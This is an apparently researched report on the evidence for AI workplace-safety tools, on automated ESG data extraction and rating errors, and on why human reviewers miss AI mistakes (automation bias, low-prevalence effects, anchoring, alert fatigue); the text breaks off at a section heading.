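Jetha, Bakhtari and colleagues (2025), in *Do occupational health and safety tools that utilize artificial intelligence have a measurable impact ...?*, searched six databases for research published from 2018 onwards, last updating the search in January 2024. To qualify, a study had to test a particular AI safety tool, compare it with something, and report injuries, illnesses or deaths among workers.

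The search produced 1,255 articles. The team read 359 in full and found two that qualified. They rated one medium quality and the other low. Their paper doesn't name the low-quality study or explain what it tested, because they included only medium- and high-quality studies in their synthesis.

The medium-quality study was a randomised trial of a chatbot for stiff necks, stiff shoulders and back pain among 94 engineers and clerical workers in Japan. For 12 weeks, 48 of them received daily phone messages prompting them to do exercises of no more than a minute, and could ask the chatbot questions. The other 46 had a three-minute exercise routine during a break provided by the company. The share with severe symptoms fell from 77% to 33% in the chatbot group and from 76% to 67% in the other group. Three-quarters of the chatbot group said their pain had improved, compared with 7% of the others.

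That is a large difference, though the workers rated their own pain and knew whether they were using the chatbot. The study tested exercise reminders for desk workers, so it provides no evidence that a camera or a wearable alarm prevents accidents in a warehouse.

Jetha and colleagues conclude that it may be too early to recommend the widespread use of AI for health and safety at work. Their conclusion reflects an absence of evidence rather than evidence that the tools fail. They excluded laboratory pilots, case studies and anything outside peer-reviewed journals, and they acknowledge that private firms may hold unpublished results. About 10% of the articles excluded at the full-text stage examined an AI workplace-safety tool but did not measure injuries or illness.

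The search is now almost three years old, and the products have changed since. Newer publications do not suggest that the gap has closed. Jetha and Bowring still described studies of how AI affects workers' health and safety as limited in *How can occupational health and safety research adapt to the age of artificial intelligence?* (November 2026). They point out that AI products can change faster than academics can test them, so a careful trial may be out of date when it is published. Jetha is now working on a review that the team will keep updating.

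Evidence is often thin in workplace safety generally. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, found that systematic reviews were few, narrow and uneven in quality. It would be unfair to demand proof from camera suppliers that nobody demands from training providers, but large trials are possible. *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* reports a field experiment with 12,761 small and medium-sized firms, in which researchers encouraged managers and workers to cooperate on safety. The firms that received this encouragement did more safety training and had fewer and less severe accidents. The experiment did not involve AI, but researchers could test a camera system in the same way.

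That experiment's size matters because injuries are rare enough that small studies can easily miss a real effect. US warehouses recorded 4.8 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2024. If a camera system reduced that rate by a fifth, a trial would need about 7,400 workers with the system and as many without it, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A single warehouse cannot provide this evidence, and in practice the trial would need even more workers because people at the same site share hazards and managers.

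### Suppliers' injury figures

Suppliers publish injury figures. Voxel's *How to Reduce Warehouse Injuries* advertises software that runs on existing security cameras, and claims a 77% reduction in injuries "when combined with traditional safety measures". The figure comes from Americold, a cold-storage company with more than 200 warehouses, but another Voxel article attributes it to "a single facility".

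The reduction may be real, but the cameras may not have caused it. Voxel describes no comparison group, so nobody can tell what would have happened without them. The "traditional safety measures" may have caused much of it. Voxel also chose which customer to write about, and a supplier with many customers will have some whose injuries fell for unrelated reasons.

The timing of a purchase can also make such a product look more effective than it is. Voxel's *Americold Saved $1.1M Annually and Reduced Injures By 77%* says that Americold had an above-average injury rate, which was costing it over a million dollars a year at several of its distribution centres. An unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one, whatever the company does, because part of what made it bad was chance. This is called regression to the mean. At the US average rate, a warehouse with 100 workers would expect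 about five injuries a year, but by luck alone it could have nine one year and two the next, a fall of 78%.

Voxel also reports that near-misses involving vehicles at Vertical Cold Storage fell by 98% in six months, while recordable injuries fell by 21%. A buyer who saw only the first figure would expect far too large a fall in injuries. Near-misses are useful to track because they happen often enough to count, but people can learn to avoid whatever the camera counts as a near-miss, and many injuries don't involve vehicles.

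Even a true injury figure can mislead if it covers only one kind of injury. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes a comparison of Amazon's robotic warehouses with its traditional ones. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, which increased sharply at busy times such as Prime Day. A supplier could quote only the first figure, which is accurate but leaves out the non-severe injuries. The comparison covers robots that move goods rather than safety cameras, and the two kinds of warehouse may differ in other ways.

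An employer with several sites could learn more than these case studies show by introducing alerts in stages. It could first record detections for a few months without sending alerts, then turn alerts on at half of the sites, chosen at random, and at the rest later. All sites would count severe and minor injuries in the same way throughout. The trial might still be too small to settle the effect on injuries, as explained above, but it would at least separate the effect of the alerts from that of a bad year.

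### Stress and loss of control

The employer should also use that trial to check how the monitored workers are doing. Jobs that combine heavy demands with little control are especially likely to cause psychological and physical strain, and monitoring can change both the demands and the control. The warehouse camera adds a demand because the picker has to work in the way the software requires as well as meet the order target. It also reduces control if the picker can no longer judge when a short cut is safe, cannot see what the camera recorded, and doesn't know who else will see it. Jetha and Bowring list heightened strain and lower autonomy among the likely effects of continuous monitoring, but add that AI tools that support decisions may reduce some workers' mental load.

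EU-OSHA notes that workers may suspect the footage is being used to evaluate their performance, which can cause anxiety and lower morale. The Irish developer advises managers to explain that the system is there to prevent accidents, not to track anyone's movements. Yet the same product can detect whether someone is authorised to enter an area, which requires some way of telling people apart. The explanation is more convincing if the employer has also made it technically difficult to use the footage for anything else. EU-OSHA also warns that safety staff who watch the system's data all day can suffer from information overload and fatigue.

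The evidence for such harms is limited. The November 2026 review by Schulte and colleagues covered 216 sources, but only 89 were primary research. Most of those were surveys or similar studies at a single point in time, which can show that two things occur together but not that one causes the other. Primary research made up 14 of the 60 sources on improper monitoring, management or selection, and 52 of the 99 on stress and overwork. Schulte and colleagues describe the science as being in its infancy and caution against using such counts to measure the size of a hazard. They also excluded sources that dealt only with the benefits of AI, so their review cannot show whether the harms outweigh the benefits.

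Across EU member states in 2021, the share of businesses using AI correlated strongly with the rate of workplace accidents (*r* = 0.717, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). However, this compares countries rather than workplaces, and countries where more firms use AI may also record accidents more fully. A more relevant study found that workers exposed to AI-based supervision or control had higher odds of reporting accidents and injuries, but employers may have introduced such supervision where the work was already dangerous.

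An experiment avoids this problem by assigning conditions at random. Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, asked 2,172 Dutch adults to read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker whose factory introduces a new safety system. In every version, the system continuously monitors for faulty machines, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue, and recommends what to do. The versions differed only in whether human supervisors, AI, or both together did the monitoring.

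Compared with people who read about human supervisors, people who read about AI expected the worker to be less satisfied with the job, by 0.15 standard deviations (roughly a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale), and to find it less meaningful, by 0.11 standard deviations. They considered AI just as effective at improving safety, but less respectful of privacy and dignity.

Adding human supervisors to the AI hardly helped, although Nikolova had predicted that it would soften the effect. Expected satisfaction was still 0.12 standard deviations lower than with supervisors alone, and expected meaningfulness was 0.11 lower. Keeping a person in the loop may not make camera monitoring acceptable to workers.

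The effects are small and based on opinions about an imaginary job. Only about half of the respondents had jobs. The experiment also compared AI with constant monitoring by people, so it doesn't measure the effect of introducing monitoring where there was none. Evidence from real jobs is more reassuring, though it concerns AI in general. Nikolova cites national studies from Finland and Germany which suggest that AI has not yet had a large effect on well-being at work. Neither finding shows how a picker would feel after a year of being monitored by a vest detector, and Fiegler-Rudol and colleagues found few studies that followed workers' stress or mental health beyond a short pilot.

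Fewer than half of the sources that Schulte and colleagues reviewed proposed ways to control the hazards, such as consulting workers or limiting the workload that an algorithm may set, and almost nobody had tested these proposals either.

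## How are ESG data and ratings automated, and where do errors arise?

Software now automates much of the process of turning companies' records into ESG data and ratings, and each step can add an error that carries through to later steps. The injury rate is a useful example to trace because it starts with the kind of record a workplace-safety system keeps.

### How safety records become ESG data

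Companies commonly express injuries as the number of recordable cases per 200,000 hours worked. A recordable case is, broadly, a work-related injury or illness that needs more than first aid or keeps somebody from their normal duties. A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so the rate is roughly the number of cases per 100 full-time workers:

injury rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked.

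Suppose the company that owns the invented warehouse has 500 employees who together work a million hours a year, and six of them have recordable injuries that year. The injury rate is 6 × 200,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1.2. If the company leaves out two of the six injuries, the rate falls to 0.8, and its workplaces look a third safer than they are.

A company's injury count can miss two cases without anyone falsifying a record. For example, a forklift clips a picker's ankle and the camera software sends an alert, but the supervisor can't see any contact in the still image and dismisses it as a false alarm. The picker, an agency worker hoping for a permanent job, doesn't report the injury. A week later, the site manager records a cut as first aid although it needed stitches. At the end of the year, head office counts four cases in the log and publishes an injury rate of 0.8.

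Better detection can raise a company's injury rate even when the work is no more dangerous. If a new camera system reveals two previously unrecorded injuries a year, the rate rises from 0.8 to 1.2, and an investor who sees only the rate may conclude that the company has become careless. The rate also depends on whose hours are counted. If the company includes another 500,000 hours of office work, the rate for the same six cases falls back to 0.8. That is legitimate for a company-wide rate, but it makes the warehouse look safer than a competitor's warehouse if the competitor reports only its warehouse staff.

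Data providers are badly placed to notice any of this. MSCI, the largest ESG rating provider, states in its *Procedures of Engagement with Rated Items* that it makes no on-site visits. Clarity AI, which relies heavily on algorithms, lists the reliability of companies' disclosures as an assumption in its *ESG Rating Methodology* (2026). Where the law requires auditors to compare the report with the site's own records, they have a better chance of noticing.

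### From the report to the database

The company now publishes its rate of 1.2 in a long PDF. *EulerESG* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds such figures with a language model. The system splits the report into passages and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. In the next step, called retrieval, it searches the passages for the metric by keyword and compares their embeddings with that of a longer description of the metric. It ranks the results and keeps the best five.

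In the extraction step, a language model uses those five passages to classify the metric as fully, partly or not disclosed, and copies out the value. If the injury rate appears only in an appendix table, under the abbreviation TRIR, that table may not be among the five passages. The model then records the metric as not disclosed. In the database, this error looks the same as a company's decision not to disclose the figure.

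The model can also find the right table but copy the wrong cell, such as last year's rate, next year's target, or the rate for one country. The wrong value still looks plausible and has a genuine page reference.

Next, the software has to convert injury rates to the same units. Some companies report injuries per million hours and others per 200,000 hours, so the same injury rate can appear as 6.0 or 1.2. If the software does not divide the per-million figure by five, the company looks five times as dangerous as a competitor with the same record.

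Providers combine this kind of software with people. Clarity AI uses automatic extraction and human collectors, some from outside contractors, while its own staff handle quality control and the more complex data. For some data, collectors enter the same value twice. For other data, the platform compares the software's value with one entered by hand. Before releasing new data, Clarity AI checks whether each value falls within a preset range, how much it has changed since the previous year, and whether any components add up to more than their total. It withholds values that fail these checks.

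These tests would probably catch a rate of 6.0 if last year's was 1.3, but they would miss a 1.3 copied from last year's column because the figure has not changed.

ISS STOXX, another large provider, describes a similar process in its *E&S Raw Data Methodology*, in which software flags unusual values and experienced analysts review the accuracy of the collected data. MSCI's *Data Quality Controls and Data Updates Policy* (2026) promises "adequate data quality controls" and leaves the details to a separate document. Customers can learn from descriptions like these that somebody checks the data, but not how long a check takes or how many errors it finds.

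Providers can find factual errors with little effort by letting companies check their own data, but companies can also use this contact to influence their ratings. *ESG Ratings Management* found that firms able to engage with a rater during the rating process did so, and that the resulting improvements appeared cosmetic, with no evidence of real changes in the firms' behaviour.

### From the database to the rating

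Many companies don't publish an injury rate, so the provider has to decide how to handle the missing figure. Clarity AI uses machine-learning models to estimate some missing figures from more than 300 features of a company, such as its industry, location and revenue. Such a model might give a warehouse company that publishes no injury rate a rate of 1.5 because similar companies report about that much. The estimate may be reasonable for the group but badly wrong for one company, particularly if the companies that don't publish are the ones with poor records.

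Estimates let a provider cover many more companies. Clarity AI rates about 16,000 companies primarily from reported data, and extends this to about 37,000 by using estimates. Some of the added companies are rated solely on estimates and news of controversies. Clarity AI then reaches about 86,000 by giving subsidiaries without enough data their parent company's rating, even if the two are in different industries.

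Other rules for missing data are harsher. According to *ESGLens* (Yang and Chen, 2026), the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) enters zero for yes-or-no questions when it has no information. Under a rule like this, a company gets a bad mark if an extraction model overlooks its safety policy on page 90.

The provider then converts the figures into scores and weights them. Clarity AI compares most numerical figures with those of other companies in the same industry. The injury rate belongs to employee health and safety, one of 22 subcategories. The weight of each subject depends on the industry. Language models also search incoming news, more than 250,000 articles a day, for controversies. They match articles to companies, sort them by subject and score how serious the events are, and a serious controversy lowers the rating.

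In a rating with many components, one wrong figure may hardly matter. If injuries count for 4% of a 100-point rating, and the false rate of 0.8 earns the company 75 points on injuries instead of 50, the overall rating rises by only one point. That point can still raise the company's grade if the provider converts scores into letters and the company is just below a threshold. A customer who buys the database to compare injury rates gets the full error either way.

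Providers differ on whether people may change a rating. Clarity AI generates ratings entirely by rule and allows adjustments only to correct errors. According to ISS STOXX's *Corporate Rating Methodology and Research Process*, its analysts "systematically" proofread draft ratings. MSCI combines machine learning and language processing with more than 200 analysts, as The Good Lobby's *MSCI ESG Ratings* (2024) reports, and a committee reviews some of the rating changes its model produces.

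That committee is at the centre of a dispute about human review. *The Traffic Light Effect in ESG Ratings*, a 2026 working paper by Florian Berg and three colleagues, found that companies' MSCI scores cluster just before the threshold that would change their rating, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Berg works. This suggests that MSCI held ratings steady when the data justified a change. Investors have a reason to welcome stable ratings, since changing a portfolio costs money.

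MSCI (2026) rejects the claim. It says that the committee intervenes only in "limited, defined instances", that it discloses any adjustments, and that clients can see the scores before adjustment. It also says that the researchers could not fully replicate its scoring for 2014 to 2022, and that the current scores of about 9,000 issuers show no such bunching. The current scores are weak evidence about the earlier period, though MSCI adds that it dealt with past patterns through published changes to its method. The disclosure MSCI describes is important either way, because customers can judge a human override only by comparing the ratings before and after it.

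Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2024) conclude in *The economic impact of ESG ratings* that fund managers use ratings mainly to comply with ESG mandates (rules about what a fund may hold) and less as new information about a company. In the year after a downgrade, shares returned 2.37% less than expected. They found no significant effect on how much companies then invested, and companies changed their practices only in governance. A better injury rating may therefore attract investors without making work safer.

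### What tests of language models have found

Researchers, including Ding and colleagues and Yang and Chen, have tested language models on ESG reports in several ways, with very different results. *ESG-Bench* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports human checks of answers written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. *Empirical Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Saad, Borrelli and colleagues, 2026) compares seven small models that an organisation can run on its own computers.

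| Test | Models and material | Who decided what was right | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Five models; one report from each of four companies | The researchers extracted the values by hand | An exact match, including a correct "not disclosed" | 0.91–0.95 |
| Saad and colleagues | Seven open models; 100 questions drawn from 498 reports | A language model wrote the reference answers, and the same model judged | Overlap between the claims in the answer and the reference | 0.387–0.449 |
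| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4o; 270 questions on 94 reports | Doctoral students read the reports | A complete answer that the report supports | 46.7% |
| Yang and Chen | ChatGPT; one question on one report | The researchers looked up each claim | The claim appears in the report | 8 of 10 |

Scores in the EulerESG test differed widely between companies, which the averages don't show. Ding and colleagues matched each company with three industries from the SASB standards, which set out what companies in each industry should report, giving 12 company-industry pairs. Every model scored 1.00 on the consumer-goods company P&G, but between 0.74 and 0.84 on BMW. On the standard for car makers, one model got only half of BMW's metrics right.

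The test also counts it as a success when the method correctly finds that a company does not disclose a metric. This may have improved the result for P&G, because one of its three industries was e-commerce, and a maker of household products probably reports few of the metrics in that standard. The test shows that the method can work, but four reports are too few to estimate an error rate for thousands of companies.

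The much lower scores in Saad and colleagues' test do not mean that the models got more than half of their facts wrong. The measure, called F1, combines the share of an answer's claims that the reference answer supports (precision) with the share of the reference's claims that appear in the answer (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If a reference answer contains two claims and a model gives both plus two other true claims, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is only 0.67. The test was also unusually strict because each model saw only one 1,000-character passage, which often contained only part of the information in the reference answer. Qwen3 came top of the seven models tested, but it also wrote the questions and judged the answers, so its lead is weak evidence that it is better than the others.

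Sun and colleagues' test is more relevant to an analyst because people checked the answers against the reports. Two annotators reviewed each answer, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 270 answers, 126 were correct, 94 were incomplete, 42 were hallucinations (the report did not support them), and in 8 cases the model failed to find an answer that was in the report. The researchers varied the wording of the questions to provoke hallucinations, and many questions asked for a description rather than a number, so GPT-4o might do better at filling in a database field.

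Training can reduce these errors. Sun and colleagues trained a small Meta model to answer questions in four steps: identify the subject of the question, look for relevant text in the passage, decide whether that text contains an answer, and then reply. On 300 test questions, about half of which had no answer in the passage, the model's accuracy rose from 76% to 96%.

Yang and Chen looked at whether page references make errors visible. They asked the model for the total energy consumption of the chip maker TSMC, and it returned ten claims, each with a page number. Eight matched the report. The other two were near-copies of examples the researchers had put in the prompt to show the format they wanted. An analyst would have found the problem by opening the cited pages, but not by taking the page numbers as a sign of accuracy.

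Even the score of eight out of ten overstates how well the system performed. TSMC's report gives its energy consumption in 2023 as 24,700 gigawatt-hours, but none of the eight correct claims contains this number. They are about savings, targets, suppliers and, in one case, water. The only claim that gave a total was invented, and its figure, "500 GW", is in a unit of power rather than energy.

The newest large commercial models in these four tests date from 2025. Lee and Kim (2026), in *ESGPT*, tested more recent ones, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 9,514 examples. A much smaller model they had trained on ESG material scored highest overall, at 66.96%, although GPT-5.1 was best at answering questions. But most of the 21 tasks involved classifying text, and the questions were multiple-choice, so the results are weak evidence of how accurately models copy figures from a report. Language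 models have improved a great deal since 2025, and a provider that uses the strongest ones probably makes fewer errors than the older tests suggest, but it has to test them on its own fields and reports to find out how many.

### What 95% accuracy means for a database

Suppose the invented data provider uses a model to extract 200 values from each of 250 company reports, and the model gets 95% of them right. The database then contains 2,500 errors among 50,000 values. If an analyst spends three minutes checking each value, the whole check takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person, and finds an average of one error per hour even if the analyst misses none.

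If accuracy rises to 99%, 500 errors remain and the check takes as long as before, so the analyst now works for five hours to find each one. The vest detector had the same problem when breaches became rare. People may not be able to stay attentive for that long. A provider can save time by checking the riskiest values first, but it needs a way to predict which ones they are.

Small error rates also add up within a rating. If a rating uses 20 extracted values, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In practice, errors cluster in difficult reports, as they did with BMW, so more than 36% of ratings will have no errors, while others will have several.

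Three minutes is reasonable for opening a page and comparing two numbers, but too short for checking a blank field, because the analyst has to search the whole report to confirm that the figure isn't there. If analysts check only the values the model extracted, they won't find any figures it missed.

### Errors of fact and disagreements of judgement

All the errors in that calculation are factual, since the database does not match the report. A rating also depends on estimates and judgements, which an analyst cannot check against the report.

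| Statement about the warehouse company | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| It reported an injury rate of 1.2 | The page in its report |
| It had six recordable cases | The site's injury records, which the data provider doesn't have |
| It published no rate, but its rate is probably about 1.5 | Its actual rate, if it ever publishes one |
| Injuries should count for 4% of its rating | No document, because this is a choice |

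Clarity AI makes a similar distinction. Its *Regulatory Disclosures* describes its ratings as opinions that "do not represent statements of fact". Its complaints procedure covers factual errors and how it applied its method, but not general disagreement with the method.

Some benchmarks obscure the difference by assigning correct answers to questions of judgement. In one of Lee and Kim's examples, the shipping company A.P. Møller bought a maker of recyclable food packaging, and the models had to classify the event's importance for ESG as low, medium or high. The official answer was "high", but DeepSeek's model classified it as "medium" and GPT as "low". A reasonable analyst could defend any of the three. A model that Lee and Kim trained on similar examples may do well partly because it has learned how the annotators tend to label such cases.

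Attempts to predict ratings have the same problem. Yang and Chen used a language model to summarise the environmental parts of about 300 reports, then trained a second model to predict each company's LSEG score from the summaries. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.48, so the predictions accounted for about 23% of the variation. A higher correlation would show that the system had learned to reproduce LSEG's scores more closely, but it would not show whether those scores were right.

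Their results may contain more text copied from the prompt. Their prompt for these summaries used the example of a target to cut carbon emissions by 30% by 2025, and the same target appears in the results as the answer to questions about carbon intensity, water use and biodiversity. The model also labelled the same sentence about manufacturing emissions "positive" in one place and "negative" in another. A reviewer can catch an inconsistency like this without knowing which label is correct.

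### Why rating providers disagree

Providers disagree too much about the same companies for their ESG ratings to be treated as facts. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six providers' ratings of the same 924 companies, using data from 2014. Correlations between pairs of providers ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99. Agreement was lowest on governance, where the average correlation was 0.30. The average for social ratings, which include safety at work, was 0.42.

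They attributed the disagreement to three causes. Providers can cover different subjects (scope), use different indicators for the same subject (measurement), or give the subjects different importance (weight). An invented example shows how these combine. Provider A scores the warehouse company on safety and emissions, and provider B's rating differs from A's in three ways:

| Change | Rating after the change | Cause |
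|---|---|---|
| Provider A: safety 80, emissions 60, equal weights | 70 | |
| B judges safety by court cases instead of the injury rate, which gives 50 | 55 | Measurement |
| B adds lobbying, with a score of 30, as a fifth of the rating | 50 | Scope |
| B moves a tenth of the total weight from emissions to safety | 49 | Weight |

The two providers differ by 21 points. Measurement accounts for 15 of these, scope for five and weight for one, although the exact split depends on the order of the changes.

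Berg and colleagues did this statistically for the real ratings. They sorted all 709 of the providers' indicators into 64 categories, averaged the indicators in each category into a score, and estimated how each provider combines the scores. Measurement explained 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight 6%. An analysis of 2017 data that excluded one provider gave very similar results. The data predate today's language models, but providers still have to choose which subjects to cover and which indicators to use, however they collect their data.

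The 56% is probably a mixture of judgement and error. One provider may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases, and either may have copied a number wrongly. Most providers do not share their raw data, so the study cannot separate judgement from error. More accurate extraction would remove the copying errors but would not change which indicators providers choose. It could also make ratings look more reliable than they are, if customers take an accurate database as proof that the score is objective.

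Berg and colleagues also found what they call a rater effect. A company that scores high with a provider in one category is more likely to score high with that provider in the others. The effect explains 15% of the variation in category scores, after accounting for the company and the category. An analyst's overall impression of a company could produce this pattern. Software that scores each subject separately might reduce it, but a language model influenced by a report's confident tone could have the same bias.

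This disagreement is likely to last. Credit ratings can be tested against whether borrowers default, whereas Berg (2025) points out that ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that if regulators forced providers to use one method, they would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. They still find useful information in the ratings, especially about the relationship between ESG scores and share returns.

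## Why do human reviewers miss AI errors?

Both invented cases depend on a person to catch the software's errors. Psychologists and engineers began studying this job decades ago, in cockpits and control rooms, and have found several reasons people do it badly. Most of these lead reviewers to accept wrong outputs, but others lead them to reject correct ones.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) writes that designers of automated industrial plants may see the human operator as unreliable and automate as much of the work as they can. The operator still has to do the tasks the designers could not automate, and also has to check that the automatic system is working.

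Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." She saw a contradiction in installing a system because it does the job better than a person, then relying on a person to notice when it does the job badly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, even though the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough.

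An ESG analyst can usually check a figure against the page it came from, but an estimated injury rate has no such page. An analyst who has to approve one is in much the same position as the operator in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation", who has to monitor a computer's decisions without being able to check them fully.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cite Bainbridge among the researchers who studied these questions long before today's AI, and think the scale and opacity of current systems make the problem harder.

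### Accepting what the machine proposes

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, without enough checking. It produces two kinds of error, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for security flaws in software. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst approves last year's injury rate because the model proposed it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a supervisor might walk past someone without a safety vest because the tablet gave no warning.

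Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for errors of commission among 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without AI followed a wrong AI estimate to the wrong side. In 29 others, the AI estimate corrected an expert's mistake.

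The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so experts gave in more than 7% of the time when the AI was wrong. But people's judgments vary when they see the same image twice, and no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 might have changed their answer anyway. The AI also brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average.

An experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to the analyst's job. In it, 2,784 people saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as confused digits, and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only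 31% of the errors that they had to find by applying the definitions in their instructions, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company.

Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. This extra work made them reject fewer figures and miss more errors. People with favourable attitudes to AI also missed more errors, while sceptics caught more but rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

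These were online workers, and a trained analyst would know the definitions better. The pattern is still worrying for a data provider, because a figure that covers one factory instead of the whole company can look plausible and pass an automatic range check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for their decisions.

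### Losing attention when errors are rare

Bainbridge, citing experiments on vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An analyst can presumably click "approve" just as inattentively.

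Rare targets are also harder to find in short tasks. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it affects trained radiologists and airport security staff and that researchers have found it hard to reduce. In the experiment in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people missed a smaller share of targets as the targets became more common.

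This research is about searching images, so it applies most directly to the supervisor. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) raises a similar concern about AI outputs in general, that automation bias makes errors especially hard to catch when a system is highly reliable. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. An analyst whose model is right 95% of the time receives, on average, one wrong figure in 20, and may well catch a smaller share of errors than the experiment suggests.

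### Looking for evidence that the AI is right

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who knows that the AI is usually right starts with such a belief. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report two experiments in which people judged an AI's answers to difficult questions.

In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got three of the four right. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%.

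Participants moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. With the average shift, someone who started out 50% confident in the model's answer would end up 69% confident if it was wrong and 82% confident if it was right. Half of the participants had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more.

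The second experiment gave 106 freelancers far more time. Over several weeks they worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question they stated how confident they were, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and its accuracy was again 75%. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. Freelancers with the list finished with 73% accuracy, compared with 74% for those without it, and the difference was not significant.

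People were more confident in the AI's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong. The same happened in a later group who received $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so a diligent reader will find plenty of support for it.

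Another possible explanation is that the AI failed on questions where the information online is misleading, in which case research would also have misled people who had never seen its answer. Ten people did the task without AI and averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 other participants, but ten people are too few to show whether this explanation is right. The models are also old, and few of the participants could have been experts in all of these subjects.

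An analyst can make the same mistake with the contractor's death in the footnote. If the page the model cites states that no employees died, it seems to confirm the entry of zero.

### Anchoring and time pressure

Anchoring means that people's estimates shift towards a number they have seen. In the pathology experiment, experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier figure and 0.44 to the AI's in their final estimates. An expert who had said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically give a final estimate near 30%.

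Averaging two opinions is sensible if both are good and independent. But the AI's figure influenced the experts even when it was inaccurate, although less strongly. A score on the supervisor's tablet, such as "no vest: 0.97", could similarly affect how the supervisor sees an unclear image. The score comes from the same software that may have mistaken a carton for a missing vest, so it is not an independent opinion about the alert.

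Rosbach and colleagues also put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The weight experts gave the AI rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. Experts abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown, but in those cases their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it, compared with 19 without it. That comparison is based on very few cases, and a countdown is different from a long queue of work. Results from earlier studies conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation, so the effect on a busy supervisor is uncertain.

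### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge observed that people lose physical skills they don't use and find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be out of practice when something goes wrong. The operator also lacks a feel for the current situation. People who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel by watching the process.

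Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the time, and Bainbridge reported concern that later generations would not have their skills. Operators of the most successful systems might then need the most training, because they would get so little practice.

A data provider could have the same problem. Analysts who used to extract figures by hand know where companies mention contractors' deaths, while a recruit who has only approved a model's figures may not think to look. Two recent findings are consistent with this, though neither tests it. In the pathology experiment, experts with more years in the field relied slightly less on the AI. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who got fluent AI help felt they understood a subject well when they had learned the least.

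### Ignoring too many alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less carefully to alerts after seeing many that were false or unimportant. It can lead a reviewer to reject a correct output, which is the opposite mistake to automation bias. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) note that accidents in highly automated industries often follow an inadequate response to an alarm. Bainbridge had already warned that large numbers of flashing red lights would confuse operators.

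The problem is worst where the hazard is rare, as in the earlier warehouse example, where 198 of the week's 293 alerts were false. A supervisor who has learned to expect false alerts may dismiss an unclear image that shows a real breach. The same supervisor may also assume that an aisle with no alert is safe when the software has missed a breach.

### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

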